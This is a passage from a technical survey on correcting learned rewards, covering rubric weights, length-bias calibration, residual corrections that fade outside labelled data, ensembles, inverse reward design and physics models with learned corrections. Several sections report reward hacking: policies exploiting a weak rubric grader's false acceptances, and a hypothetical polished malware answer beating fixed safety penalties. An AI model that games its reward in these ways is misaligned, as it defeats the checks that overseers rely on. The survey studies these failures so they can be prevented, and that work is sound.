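Without a base score, there is no scale to match, but the points within the rubric still matter. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, argue that fixed points express how much a criterion should count and ignore how well it separates the answers the policy currently produces. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which the probability of meeting criterion k rises with an answer's quality q:

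P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₖ(q − bₖ))).

Here bₖ is the criterion's difficulty and aₖ is how sharply the criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Criteria with a high aₖ count for more. The method raised the average score by 1.7 points over GRPO with the usual rubric reward. The model assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful for safety, where a polite answer can be dangerous.

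The table shows which methods correct a reward model and which do without one.

| Method | Source of the rules | Role of the learned reward model | How the weights are set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Researchers | Rules added to it | Normalisation |
| Mu and colleagues | Researchers | Rules added to it | Fit to rankings |
| Wang and Xiong | DeepSeek-R1, from preferences | Rules added to it | One factor, by hand |
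| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | Learns from labels based on the rules | Equal |
| *Autorubric* | Experts, for each prompt | None | In the rubric |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Rubric for each prompt | None | Item response model |

Laboratories have both added rules to a learned reward and used rules in place of one. Mu and colleagues designed their additive version for a production chatbot that OpenAI retrains periodically. According to Wang and Xiong, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on rules for accuracy and format instead of a learned reward, to reduce reward hacking. That works where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Wang and Xiong describe rule-based methods for preferences as largely proprietary, with few published rule sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how common the additive version now is.

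### Subtracting a known bias

Sometimes a developer knows what is wrong with a reward model in general but has no labels to measure the error. Many reward models score long answers too highly, for example. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

r0(x) = r(x) + b(length of x).

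The correction g is then −b. To estimate b, they assume that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If so, any trend in the average score as answers get longer must be bias. They fit a smooth curve m(length) through the scores of many answers and subtract it. The corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

r0(A) − r0(B) − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)].

Suppose answer A has 1,000 characters and scores 2.0, while answer B has 2,000 characters and scores 2.6. If answers of these lengths average 1.2 and 2.0, we would expect B to lead by 0.8 points because of its length. It leads by only 0.6, so after the correction A is ahead by 0.2.

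The correction is a smooth function of one number, so a few hundred scored but unlabeled answers are enough to fit it. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models from RewardBench. It reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21, because the same penalty is too large for some reward models and too small for others. Using the penalty and the correction together raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, though four of the models got worse, by about a point at most.

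Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores to choose training examples for two language models. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for one model and 7 for the other. A measure that adjusts for length naturally favours a method that removes length bias. The correction also reduced the damage that this training did to scores on eight standard benchmarks, which is more reassuring.

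The method overcorrects to the extent that longer answers really are better. If half of the 0.8-point trend in the example reflects better content, the bias is only 0.4 points and B should stay ahead by 0.2. Pooling answers to different prompts is another weakness. A reward model trained on comparisons within each prompt can add any constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt. If it adds more for prompts that call for long answers, the difference appears in the curve as length bias.

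The same approach works for other measurable features. Subtracting the trend for headings, lists and bold text raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 1.86 points. The approach requires a feature that a program can measure and that shouldn't affect the reward, which excludes most of what a safety policy covers.

### When the rules fail

A grader's mistakes matter more during training than its accuracy before training suggests, because training reinforces the answers it accepts. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and the policy writes eight bad answers to a prompt. If the errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that the grader accepts at least one of them. If it does, the policy learns to write more answers like the ones it accepted.

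In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect using rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with no reward model. Every 25 training steps, they checked how many of the grader's newly accepted criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria. During training, the share of its newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

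Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of these mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of what the criterion required. Mu and colleagues' propositions are simpler, which should make the first kind of mistake rarer. But Mu and colleagues measured their grader's accuracy on answers written to illustrate the propositions, not on answers from a policy trained to satisfy them.

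An answer can also satisfy every rule and still be poor. One of Mu and colleagues' sample answers, to a user who asks about suicide, expresses sympathy, recommends a mental health professional twice in two sentences, and ends by saying that the assistant unfortunately cannot help with that request. It counts as ideal under their rules because it contains everything on the list, but a person in distress might find the last sentence cold.

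A better grader doesn't help with qualities that the rules leave out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges favoured the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including certain content, and few penalised padding or false statements. Rubrics don't always make answers wordier, since in the *Autorubric* experiment answers became a third shorter.

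This is a reason to keep a learned reward model in the sum, because the model may detect errors that no rule mentions. But a reward model with a length bias and criteria that reward completeness would both favor longer responses, and the two biases would add up. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a combined reward.

Applying the rules for the wrong type of request does harm even if the grader is perfect. In OpenAI's system, an automatic classifier labels training prompts by whether they call for refusal. People disagreed with the label on 10% of the prompts marked for a hard refusal and 15% of those marked as harmless. If a prompt marked for a hard refusal is actually harmless, the correction rewards the model for refusing it.

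Finally, a high enough base score can outweigh any fixed penalty. In the malware example, the fitted weights put the refusal 3 points ahead on the rules, so it beats an answer with a base score of 3 by one point. If training finds a more polished piece of malware with a base score of 4.5, that answer wins by half a point. The synthetic comparisons contained no such answer, so fitting the weights did not require a larger penalty. Scoring safety prompts by the rules alone prevents this, but it led to slightly more over-refusals in Mu and colleagues' ablation.

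## What does the correction do where there are no labels?

No comparison had covered the polished malware answer that beat the fitted rule weights. Every correction has such gaps, because labels constrain g only in the labelled region, the states and actions close enough to labelled examples. Outside that region, the values of g depend on the form the designer chose, such as a kernel, a weighted sum or a neural network.

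### Corrections that fade to zero

Suppose the delivery robot's proxy overpays by 5 points for crossing a puddle of any depth, and one exact score reveals this for a puddle 1 cm deep. The designer fits the correction with a Gaussian process, which treats g as a random function of depth. Before any labels, g has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s at every depth. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at two depths. For the squared-exponential kernel, this correlation is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference in depth and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls. Given the label, the mean and standard deviation of g at a distance d from it are

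−5 · exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and s · √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

The table uses a length scale of 1 cm and s = 5.

| Puddle depth | Distance from label | Correction | Standard deviation | Remaining overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0 | −5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 1 length scale | −3.03 | 3.98 | 1.97 |
| 3 cm | 2 length scales | −0.68 | 4.95 | 4.32 |
| 4 cm | 3 length scales | −0.06 | 5.00 | 4.94 |

At 4 cm, the correction is almost zero, so the proxy's error returns. The robot will go round a shallow puddle but drive through a deep one. The standard deviation indicates the problem, since from 3 cm on it is almost as high as before the label was added, but a policy trained on the mean doesn't use it.

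With a length scale of 3 cm, the correction at 4 cm would be −3.03. But a single label gives no information about the right length scale, and a long one would make the reward less accurate if the proxy was too high only for shallow puddles.

Other penalised corrections also tend to return to zero where there are no labels to fit, because a squared penalty is smallest at zero. For a neural network, however, a penalty on the output acts only on the steps where training computes it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute theirs on labelled runs, so nothing keeps g near zero elsewhere. Since g² can be computed without a label, a designer could apply the penalty to any stored step.

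A correction that fades to zero away from the labels can make a harmless error harmful. Suppose the proxy reward is 5 points too high at every step and all runs have the same length. The proxy then ranks every run correctly. If the correction learns from scores to subtract 5 near the labels and nothing elsewhere, the corrected reward is still 5 points too high in unlabelled situations, which gives the policy a false incentive to seek them out.

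Adding a constant term to g, with its own uncertainty, reduces this problem. If the constant has the same prior standard deviation as the part of g that fades, one label of −5 gives a correction of −2.5 far from the label, because the error there could be general or local. Ten labels of −5, all far apart, give a correction of −4.55 far from all of them.

### Falling back on the proxy or on a constant

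Outside the labelled region, a reward learned from scratch with the same kernel returns to a constant rather than to the proxy. The proxy is the better fallback if its mean squared error in that region is lower than the constant's.

In a new building with dry floors, the delivery robot's proxy still ranks routes by length, whereas a constant reward would rank them all equally. Keeping the proxy therefore helps the robot choose short routes without requiring any labels.

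Where there are no labels, a constant reward is safer than the proxy if the proxy has a loophole. Suppose the best labelled behaviour is worth 4 points, and an unlabelled one is worth 2 but has a proxy reward of 7. If the corrected reward falls back on the proxy, the policy switches to the unlabelled behaviour and loses 2 points. If it falls back on a constant of zero, the policy keeps the labelled behaviour. But if the unlabelled behaviour really were worth 7, the policy would miss out on 3 points by keeping the labelled one.

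The choice of constant also matters. If every labelled step has a negative reward, as when the robot loses a point for each metre it travels, a constant of zero makes the unlabelled region the most rewarding place for the robot to be.

### Linear corrections

A correction built as a weighted sum of features does not shrink toward zero away from the labels. Its value there depends on the features chosen, even when they fit the labels equally well. If the feature is "this floor is wet", the label at 1 cm gives a correction of −5 for a puddle of any depth, which is right in this example. If the feature is the depth in centimetres, the same label gives −5 per centimetre, or −20 at 4 cm, and the robot would accept a detour of up to 20 m where only 5 m is justified.

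Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot has two moisture sensors, and both detect every labelled puddle. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights. A squared penalty splits the correction evenly, at −2.5 each, so a puddle that only one sensor detects gets half the correction it should. An absolute-value penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is positive.

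### Neural networks, with and without a bound

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces, so far enough from the data in any direction, the output follows a straight line. The slope of that line depends on the labels, the starting weights and the details of training. One network might level off at −5 beyond a depth of 1 cm, another might reach −20 at 4 cm, and a third might turn upwards and reward the robot for deep water.

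The preference loss makes large values more likely, because it has no finite best fit when the labels are unanimous. To prevent this, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, treat each label as right with probability 1 − ε, which makes the best lead

log((1 − ε)/ε),

or 2.2 points for ε = 0.1. *STAR* also restrains the policy with a cautious estimate of future reward, calculated only from actions that the robot has already tried.

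On six simulated robot tasks, with 100 to 4,000 scripted preferences per task, *STAR* averaged 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. All the methods limited their learned rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so the bound doesn't explain the gain. The evidence from human preferences is weaker. On four maze tasks, *STAR* averaged 58.7 and the best other method 55.9, but *STAR*'s standard deviation on each task was between 10 and 17.

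Bai and colleagues learn the whole reward, and their remedy could make a residual model worse. If the proxy correctly scores one clip 15 points above another, a target gap of 2.2 points trains the correction to shrink that difference.

A bound on the output, such as the tanh that Cao and colleagues use, stops the straight line at a limit. Far from the labels, the correction is therefore often near −1 or +1 instead of zero. The bound limits both the errors the correction can introduce and those it can fix, because a correction between −1 and +1 cannot reverse the proxy's ranking of two steps that differ by more than 2 points.

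Cao and colleagues also warn in their appendix that the correction outweighs the proxy when the proxy's spread is far smaller. In unlabelled situations, this removes the main benefit of the proxy. If good and bad steps differ by only 0.3 points under the proxy, arbitrary corrections between −1 and 1 can easily decide which looks better.

### How training magnifies the errors

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, ten of which are outside the labelled region. The corrected reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 inside the region and 2 outside it. On average, the largest overestimate is 0.3 among the 990 behaviours inside the region and 3 among the ten outside it. A policy that maximises the corrected reward will pick one of those ten more than 99% of the time. In the same way, a reward with a low average test error can produce a bad policy.

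Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on this effect for a simpler kind of search, which picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. If the errors are no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate for the winner is at most

σ · √(2 ln K),

apart from any error common to all the candidates. With σ = 1, the limit is 3.0 points for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. Searching longer therefore raises the limit slowly, while doubling the size of the errors doubles it.

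As a policy changes during training, it may leave the labelled region and enter places where the errors are larger. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee doesn't cover training in which the errors change in this way. This may be why the insulin policy got worse when it trained for longer than in the repair rounds.

### Ensembles and pessimism

One remedy is pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as assigning a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. In the puddle example, subtracting one standard deviation from the correction gives −7.0 at 2 cm, −5.6 at 3 cm and −5.1 at 4 cm, so the robot now avoids deep puddles too.

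This worked well because s happened to equal the size of the proxy's error. With s = 1, the correction at 4 cm would be only −1.1. The robot would also avoid deep puddles just as firmly if the proxy had been right about them, so pessimism makes the robot safer but prevents some good behaviour.

An ordinary neural network gives no standard deviation, so designers train several networks and measure how much their estimates vary. They can subtract this variation from the average estimate or use the lowest estimate, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does.

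In a residual model, ensemble disagreement is a poor warning that an input is far from the labels, because every member adds its correction to the same proxy reward r0. If all the corrections fade to zero far from the labels, the members agree perfectly there, and the corrected reward looks most certain where it equals r0. A Gaussian process avoids this because its standard deviation depends on the distance from the labels.

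Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal an error that all the members share. Adding any function h to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged, so the scores are equally consistent with the original reward and the altered one. We can distinguish the two only with outside evidence, such as a label.

Even a partly shared error limits what averaging can do. If J members have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

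J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. With ρ = 0.5, three networks count as 1.5, and no number of them can count as more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four language-model judges counted as about 1.5.

They also compared rules for combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The table shows how often each rule picked a right answer.

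| Rule for choosing an answer | Right answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Average of five judges | 12 |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The pessimistic rules beat the plain average by a single problem, which is no evidence of an advantage. The average of five judges picked right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge and overrated its choices less, but it still missed a right answer on 32 of the 44 problems. The judges were complete reward models, so the test doesn't measure how ensembles of corrections perform. It also used only one small generator and one set of problems, so the results aren't conclusive.

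Another approach is to measure unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar examples, so large prediction errors indicate unfamiliar ones. This signal would remain when a set of corrections all return to zero. But the proof that it improves the choice of answers covers only simplified linear models and two-layer networks, and the paper says this setting is not meant to be realistic.

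*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to its reference policy during training on fixed data led to more reward hacking in later online training. This result concerns caution about the policy, so it isn't evidence against lowering uncertain rewards, but it is a reason to test the final policy even when earlier training was cautious.

### Labels that follow the policy

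One can collect a label in an unlabelled situation instead of guessing the proxy's error there. A second label at 4 cm sets the correction to −5 at that depth. But labelling every situation in advance is rarely possible. With labels two length scales apart, a region ten length scales wide in each input needs 5 labels if the correction has one input, 625 if it has four, and almost 10 million if it has ten.

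A trained policy visits only a small part of that space. Cao and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both collect labels on the current policy's behaviour, which extends the labelled region into the part the policy visits.

The drawback is that the robot first has to drive into the deep puddle, at least in simulation. Each new correction may also lead the policy into another gap in the labels, so labelling has to continue until the policy stops changing. Moving the robot to a new building can then open more gaps.

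### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) uses information that requires no labels, the environment for which the designer wrote the proxy. An engineer who wrote a reward for a dry building had no reason to think about puddles, so the reward the proxy gives for crossing one is no evidence of what the engineer wants.

Their method treats the proxy as an observation about the true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the design environment:

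P(proxy | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

Here w* contains the true weights, φ̃ contains the average feature totals of a robot that follows the proxy in the design environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the building has no puddles, the puddle entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy the designer could have written. The probability then doesn't depend on the true weight of puddles, so the robot stays as uncertain about that weight as before.

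The robot next draws a sample of weights that are consistent with the proxy and plans for the worst of them. Suppose the sampled weights for a puddle are −8, 0 and +8. The wet 10 m path has a worst-case total of −18, so the robot prefers any dry path shorter than 18 m. This is like having a correction g that is close to zero in situations like those the designer considered and unknown elsewhere. Using a fading correction amounts to assuming that the proxy is right in both kinds of situation.

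Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of the cells in the test maps but was absent from the designer's maps. A robot that used inverse reward design touched lava in substantially fewer runs than one that took the proxy literally. The advantage remained when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that covered only the three known types of terrain and could mistake lava for the target.

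Another test resembled the problem of the two moisture sensors. Its two sensors agreed on every designer's map but disagreed about some cells on the test maps. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

When planning for the worst case, the robot can look for the worst weights separately at each step or once for the whole route. Choosing them at each step worked better, because a single sample then only needs to assign a low reward to one type of terrain. The worst case also depends on where the zero of each feature lies, so the robot needs a reference point. If the features of one action are all zero, that action scores zero under every sample, and the robot picks it unless the alternative scores above zero under all of them. Using the average behaviour in the design environment as the zero point worked best.

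A robot that avoids everything new also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The inference is also slow, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Their version works only for rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes that restriction and requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible rewards be feasible.

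The more serious limitation of inverse reward design is its assumption that the proxy works in the environment it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their benchmarks violate this assumption. The tomato proxy fails in the same grid where the agent trains, so inverse reward design would treat standing on the sprinkler as evidence of what the designer wants, which is the kind of mistake that labels are needed to correct.

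The two methods could work together, with labels correcting the proxy in familiar situations and inverse reward design indicating where to be careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key use of the robot's uncertainty to be asking the designer follow-up questions. A robot that stops at its first puddle and asks about it can get the one label it needs without driving through the water.

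## How well do physics models with learned corrections extrapolate?

Scientists and engineers were adding learned corrections to physical models, such as those for the forces on a drone or the energy of a molecule, long before anyone added them to rewards. They can also usually measure what happens outside the range of their data, while reward designers have to pay for more labels to do so. In the tests described here, the corrected model did well when the physics already accounted for what had changed, and worse when only the correction could.

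### A simulator plus a discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the design its standard statistical form. Vaidyanathan (2014), in lecture slides of the same name, writes it as

observation = ρ · η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here η is the simulator, and x describes the situation, such as the size and frequency of a drug dose. The parameters θ are constants that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast the drug moves between parts of the body. The discrepancy δ is the learned correction, and ρ is a scale factor.

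In a residual reward model that learns from scores, the simulator corresponds to the proxy reward r0, the discrepancy to g, and ρ to the scale factor c. The main difference is that modellers usually fit the simulator's constants θ together with the correction, while a residual reward model freezes r0.

*Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines the discrepancy as the mismatch between the simulator and reality when the true constants are known. In practice nobody knows them, so the same data have to determine both the constants θ and the discrepancy δ.

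### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this problem with an example that one can check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator assumes a fixed efficiency, y = βx, but the real machine loses more to friction the harder it works:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope at zero effort. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows the effect of ignoring the friction and fitting β by ordinary regression. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

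| Range of effort | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

Adding data narrows the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. In the middle row, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. The estimate also depends on the range of the data, because a straight line is fitted to a different part of the curve for each range.

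O'Hagan's second example shows how inaccurate extrapolation can be. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true temperature peaks at 12.2 after 2.2 units of time. A simulator with a slightly wrong cooling law, fitted to 91 observations from the first unit of time, predicts a peak of 19.4 after 5 units. With data up to time 4, which include the peak, the estimate is 11.9 after 2.5 units.

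Adding a correction fixes the predictions within the range of the data. For the simple machine, O'Hagan used a zero-mean Gaussian process, like the one in the puddle example, and data on efforts up to 4. The prediction at an effort of 1.5 improved as data accumulated. The prediction at 6 was still acceptable, but more data didn't improve it. Predictions got worse at higher efforts, where the correction had faded to near zero and only the fitted simulator was left.

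The next table shows what that simulator predicts with two values of β.

| Effort | Real work | β = 0.65 (true efficiency) | β = 0.565 (best fit up to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 3.39 |
| 12 | 4.88 | 7.80 | 6.78 |

Using the true efficiency makes the extrapolation worse, because the wrong value already accounts for some of the friction that the model leaves out.

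### How a correction takes over from the physics

We can't separate the simulator's contribution from that of a flexible correction using the data alone. For any β, a correction equal to the real work minus βx fits every observation perfectly. O'Hagan points out that even unlimited observations would not determine the simulator's constants. Within the range of the data, every β paired with its correction makes the same predictions. But at an effort of 12, where the correction has faded, β = 0.3 predicts 3.6 units of work and β = 0.65 predicts 7.8.

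A frozen proxy reward mostly avoids this problem. Far from the labels, the reward is c·r0, where c is a scale factor the designer may fit. This ranks behaviour in the same order for any positive c, even if the correction has absorbed part of what c should explain. The problem returns if the designer refits the weights inside the proxy, such as those on speed and energy use. The correction can then hide wrong relative weights near the labels, but those weights still determine the reward far from them.

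### The smallest correction that fits

One way to choose among the combinations is to let the physics explain as much as it can. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) introduced a method called APHYNITY for systems that change over time. It models the rate of change as

dX/dt = physics(X; θ) + network(X)

and looks for the θ that needs the smallest network output. As *MetaPhysiCa* (2023) describes it, training minimises the size of the network's contribution on condition that the sum still predicts the observed motion accurately. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) explains the aim: the network should describe only what the physical model cannot.

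APHYNITY forecast three kinds of physical system about as well as models whose equations were completely known, and better than both incomplete physics models and purely learned models.

The rule always gives a single answer, but that answer can be wrong. For the simple machine, finding the smallest correction over efforts from 0.1 to 4 means minimizing the squared difference between the line and the real work. This is the same calculation as the regression with unlimited data, so β is 0.565, not 0.65. The fit attributes as much of the friction as possible to lower efficiency.

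Whether this happens depends on how similar the missing physics is to the physics already in the model. Suppose a simulator of a weight on a spring includes the spring but not air drag. Position and velocity are uncorrelated over complete swings, so changing the spring's stiffness can't make up for the missing drag, and the smallest correction leaves the stiffness right. Now suppose the simulator leaves out a stiffening term, so the true force is x + 0.2x³ and the simulator has only kx. The cube of the position is correlated with the position, so changing k can make up for part of the missing term. For swings between −1 and 1 that follow a cosine, the smallest correction gives k = 1.15 instead of 1.

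*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) separates the two parts with a related condition, orthogonality. In its basic form, the correction must not overlap with any effect of changing the constants. For the simple machine, x · δ(x) must average zero over the data, which again gives 0.565. The corrected test models matched the trends in the data, but outside the data their predictions returned to the distribution assumed at the start. The condition makes the constants meaningful, but it adds no information about how the missing physics continues beyond the data.

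### Assuming where the physics is right

To extrapolate, the modeller has to know something about the discrepancy. For the simple machine, O'Hagan constrained the correction to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and a negative slope at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions describe a machine that is perfectly efficient at very low effort and loses more as the effort rises. The conditions at zero effort also make β the slope of the real curve there, which is 0.65 by definition. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β only with realistic assumptions of this kind.

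*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) uses a different condition for the same machine: it fixes the total area under the correction. If the area is zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the real curve implies an efficiency of 0.574. If it is zero over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where the simulator is nearly right, the efficiency is 0.628. A rough idea of where the simulator works therefore removes most of the error. Reaching the true value of 0.65 requires an area of −0.6035 over the longer range, which one could specify exactly only by already knowing the friction.

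A designer can also build such an idea into the Gaussian process. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a textbook chapter for nuclear physicists, uses the kernel

K(x, x′) = c̄² (x·x′)^r · exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²).

Before any data, the standard deviation of the correction at x is c̄·x^r. With r = 0, it is the same everywhere. With r = 2, the correction and its slope are both zero at x = 0, as in O'Hagan's first two conditions. The standard deviation at x = 6 is then 16 times that at x = 1.5. The average correction still fades to zero far from the data, so the prediction there is no better, but its error bars are more realistic.

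A designer could do the same with a proxy reward that works well on dry floors but less well as the water gets deeper. If x is puddle depth, the kernel fixes the correction at zero on dry floors and leaves the reward most uncertain in deep water, so a pessimistic robot would be most careful there.

*Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) assumes that the physics model is exactly right except in one region, whose location is unknown. In its test system, an oscillator stiffens only within a certain operating band. Data from outside the band can therefore determine the spring and damping constants without interference, and whatever those constants don't explain inside the band is the discrepancy. The method tries to find the region and the missing terms, and to decide whether anything is missing at all. The tomato-watering reward is also right except in one region, but only labels that involve the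 sprinkler can reveal its error.

### A robot that throws objects into boxes

The clearest test of a learned correction in new conditions comes from *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019), which taught a robot arm to pick objects out of a bin and throw them into boxes beyond its reach. A formula for the flight of a point under gravity gives a release speed, and a network uses a camera image of the bin to predict a correction, which is added to that speed. The formula ignores air resistance and assumes that the gripper holds the object at its centre of mass. A screwdriver held by the shaft, for example, swings outwards and leaves the gripper faster than the formula predicts.

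As in residual policy learning, the correction applies to the action, but the robot learns it from measurements. A camera records where each object lands. The right correction for that landing place is the speed the robot used minus the speed the formula gives for that place, so a throw that misses its target is still a correct training example for the place where the object landed.

A simplified case shows why such a correction can work at new distances. For a 45-degree throw that lands at the height of release, the speed needed to cover a distance d is √(9.8·d), or 3.13 m/s for 1 m and 3.83 m/s for 1.5 m. Suppose the screwdriver always leaves 10% faster than the gripper moves. The right correction is then −0.28 m/s at 1 m and −0.35 m/s at 1.5 m. A robot trained only on throws of 1 m might respond to a box at 1.5 m in three ways:

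| Method | Gripper speed | Screwdriver lands at |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 3.83 m/s | 1.82 m |
| Learned speed, unchanged from 1 m | 2.85 m/s | 1.00 m |
| Formula plus the correction from 1 m | 3.55 m/s | 1.56 m |

The boxes in the experiment had an opening of 25 by 15 cm, so only the last throw goes in. The old correction is slightly off for the new distance, but the formula accounts for most of the change and the correction is small, so the remaining error is only 6 cm.

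Zeng and colleagues compared three methods on a real robot after 15,000 attempts each. The purely learned network predicted the whole throwing speed and was first trained to imitate the physics formula. The table shows the share of throws that landed in the right box.

| Test | Formula alone | Learned alone | Formula plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar objects | 61.3% | 54.2% | 84.7% |
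| Real robot, new objects | 58.5% | 52.0% | 82.3% |
| Real robot, new box positions | 62.2% | 32.7% | 83.9% |
| Simulation, familiar objects | 82.6% | 56.2% | 88.6% |
| Simulation, new objects | 50.0% | 35.0% | 66.5% |
| Simulation, new box positions | 79.6% | 26.5% | 87.2% |

With the real boxes in new positions, the corrected formula beat the formula alone by 21.7 percentage points and the learned network by 51.2. The learned network lost over a third of its accuracy when the boxes were moved, while the corrected formula lost almost none. The new positions didn't overlap with the old ones, but some may have been between them, so the test doesn't prove that the method works at much longer distances.

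The formula treats every object as the same point, so it can't account for differences between objects. In simulation, the corrected formula's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with new objects and by only 1.4 with new positions. On the real robot, new objects hardly affected accuracy, probably because the robot had trained on a much wider variety of objects. The formula thus made up for missing training data on positions, but not on objects.

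Similarly, how well a residual reward model extrapolates depends on whether its proxy or correction covers the change in environment. The delivery robot's proxy covers longer corridors in a new building, but neither the proxy nor the correction covers stairs if the old building had none.

### When the correction feeds back into the simulation

TossingBot's correction acts once per throw, so an error affects only that throw. In a climate model, the correction changes the simulated atmosphere at every time step, and the result becomes the next step's input.

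Global climate models that run for centuries divide the atmosphere into cells too wide to represent individual clouds. A model with much smaller cells is more accurate but too slow for long runs, so modellers use it to train a correction for the coarse one. They run the coarse model while pulling it towards the fine model's state, with a pull of

−(coarse value − fine value) / 3 hours.

For example, if the coarse model's air is 0.6 K too warm, the pull is −0.2 K per hour. A neural network learns to predict this pull from the temperature and humidity above each point on the map. The coarse model then runs on its own, with the network's prediction added at each step.

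*Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) reports that, in year-long simulations, adding a learned correction to a physics-based climate model reduced errors in the pattern of land temperature by 6–25% and of rainfall over land by 9–25%. But the corrected model developed other errors, in climate and circulation, about as large as those of the uncorrected model. The paper compares only these two models, so it doesn't show how a purely learned model would have done.

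Small errors matter more when they accumulate. With a 450-second time step, a bias of 0.001 K per step adds up to 0.19 K per day (192 steps) if nothing in the model counteracts it. The drift eventually takes the simulation outside the network's training range, where the network's output may push it further away. In one simulation, the air near the top of the troposphere, about 10 to 15 km up, slowly cooled until it was colder than anything in the training data. The predicted heating rate then became much larger, and the temperature drifted further, even near the ground.

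Accuracy on stored data doesn't predict this kind of failure. In one project, modellers trained 50 networks with similar accuracy on test data, but only a few kept a long simulation stable. Another correction explained at most 20–30% of the variation in individual pulls, but it still made temperature and rainfall over land more accurate in five-year simulations.

One way modellers have made the corrections safer is to limit the network's inputs and outputs. In one case, they removed the top 25 of 79 atmospheric layers from the input and shrank the corrections in those layers exponentially towards the top. Simulations totalling 36 simulated years then ran without drift.

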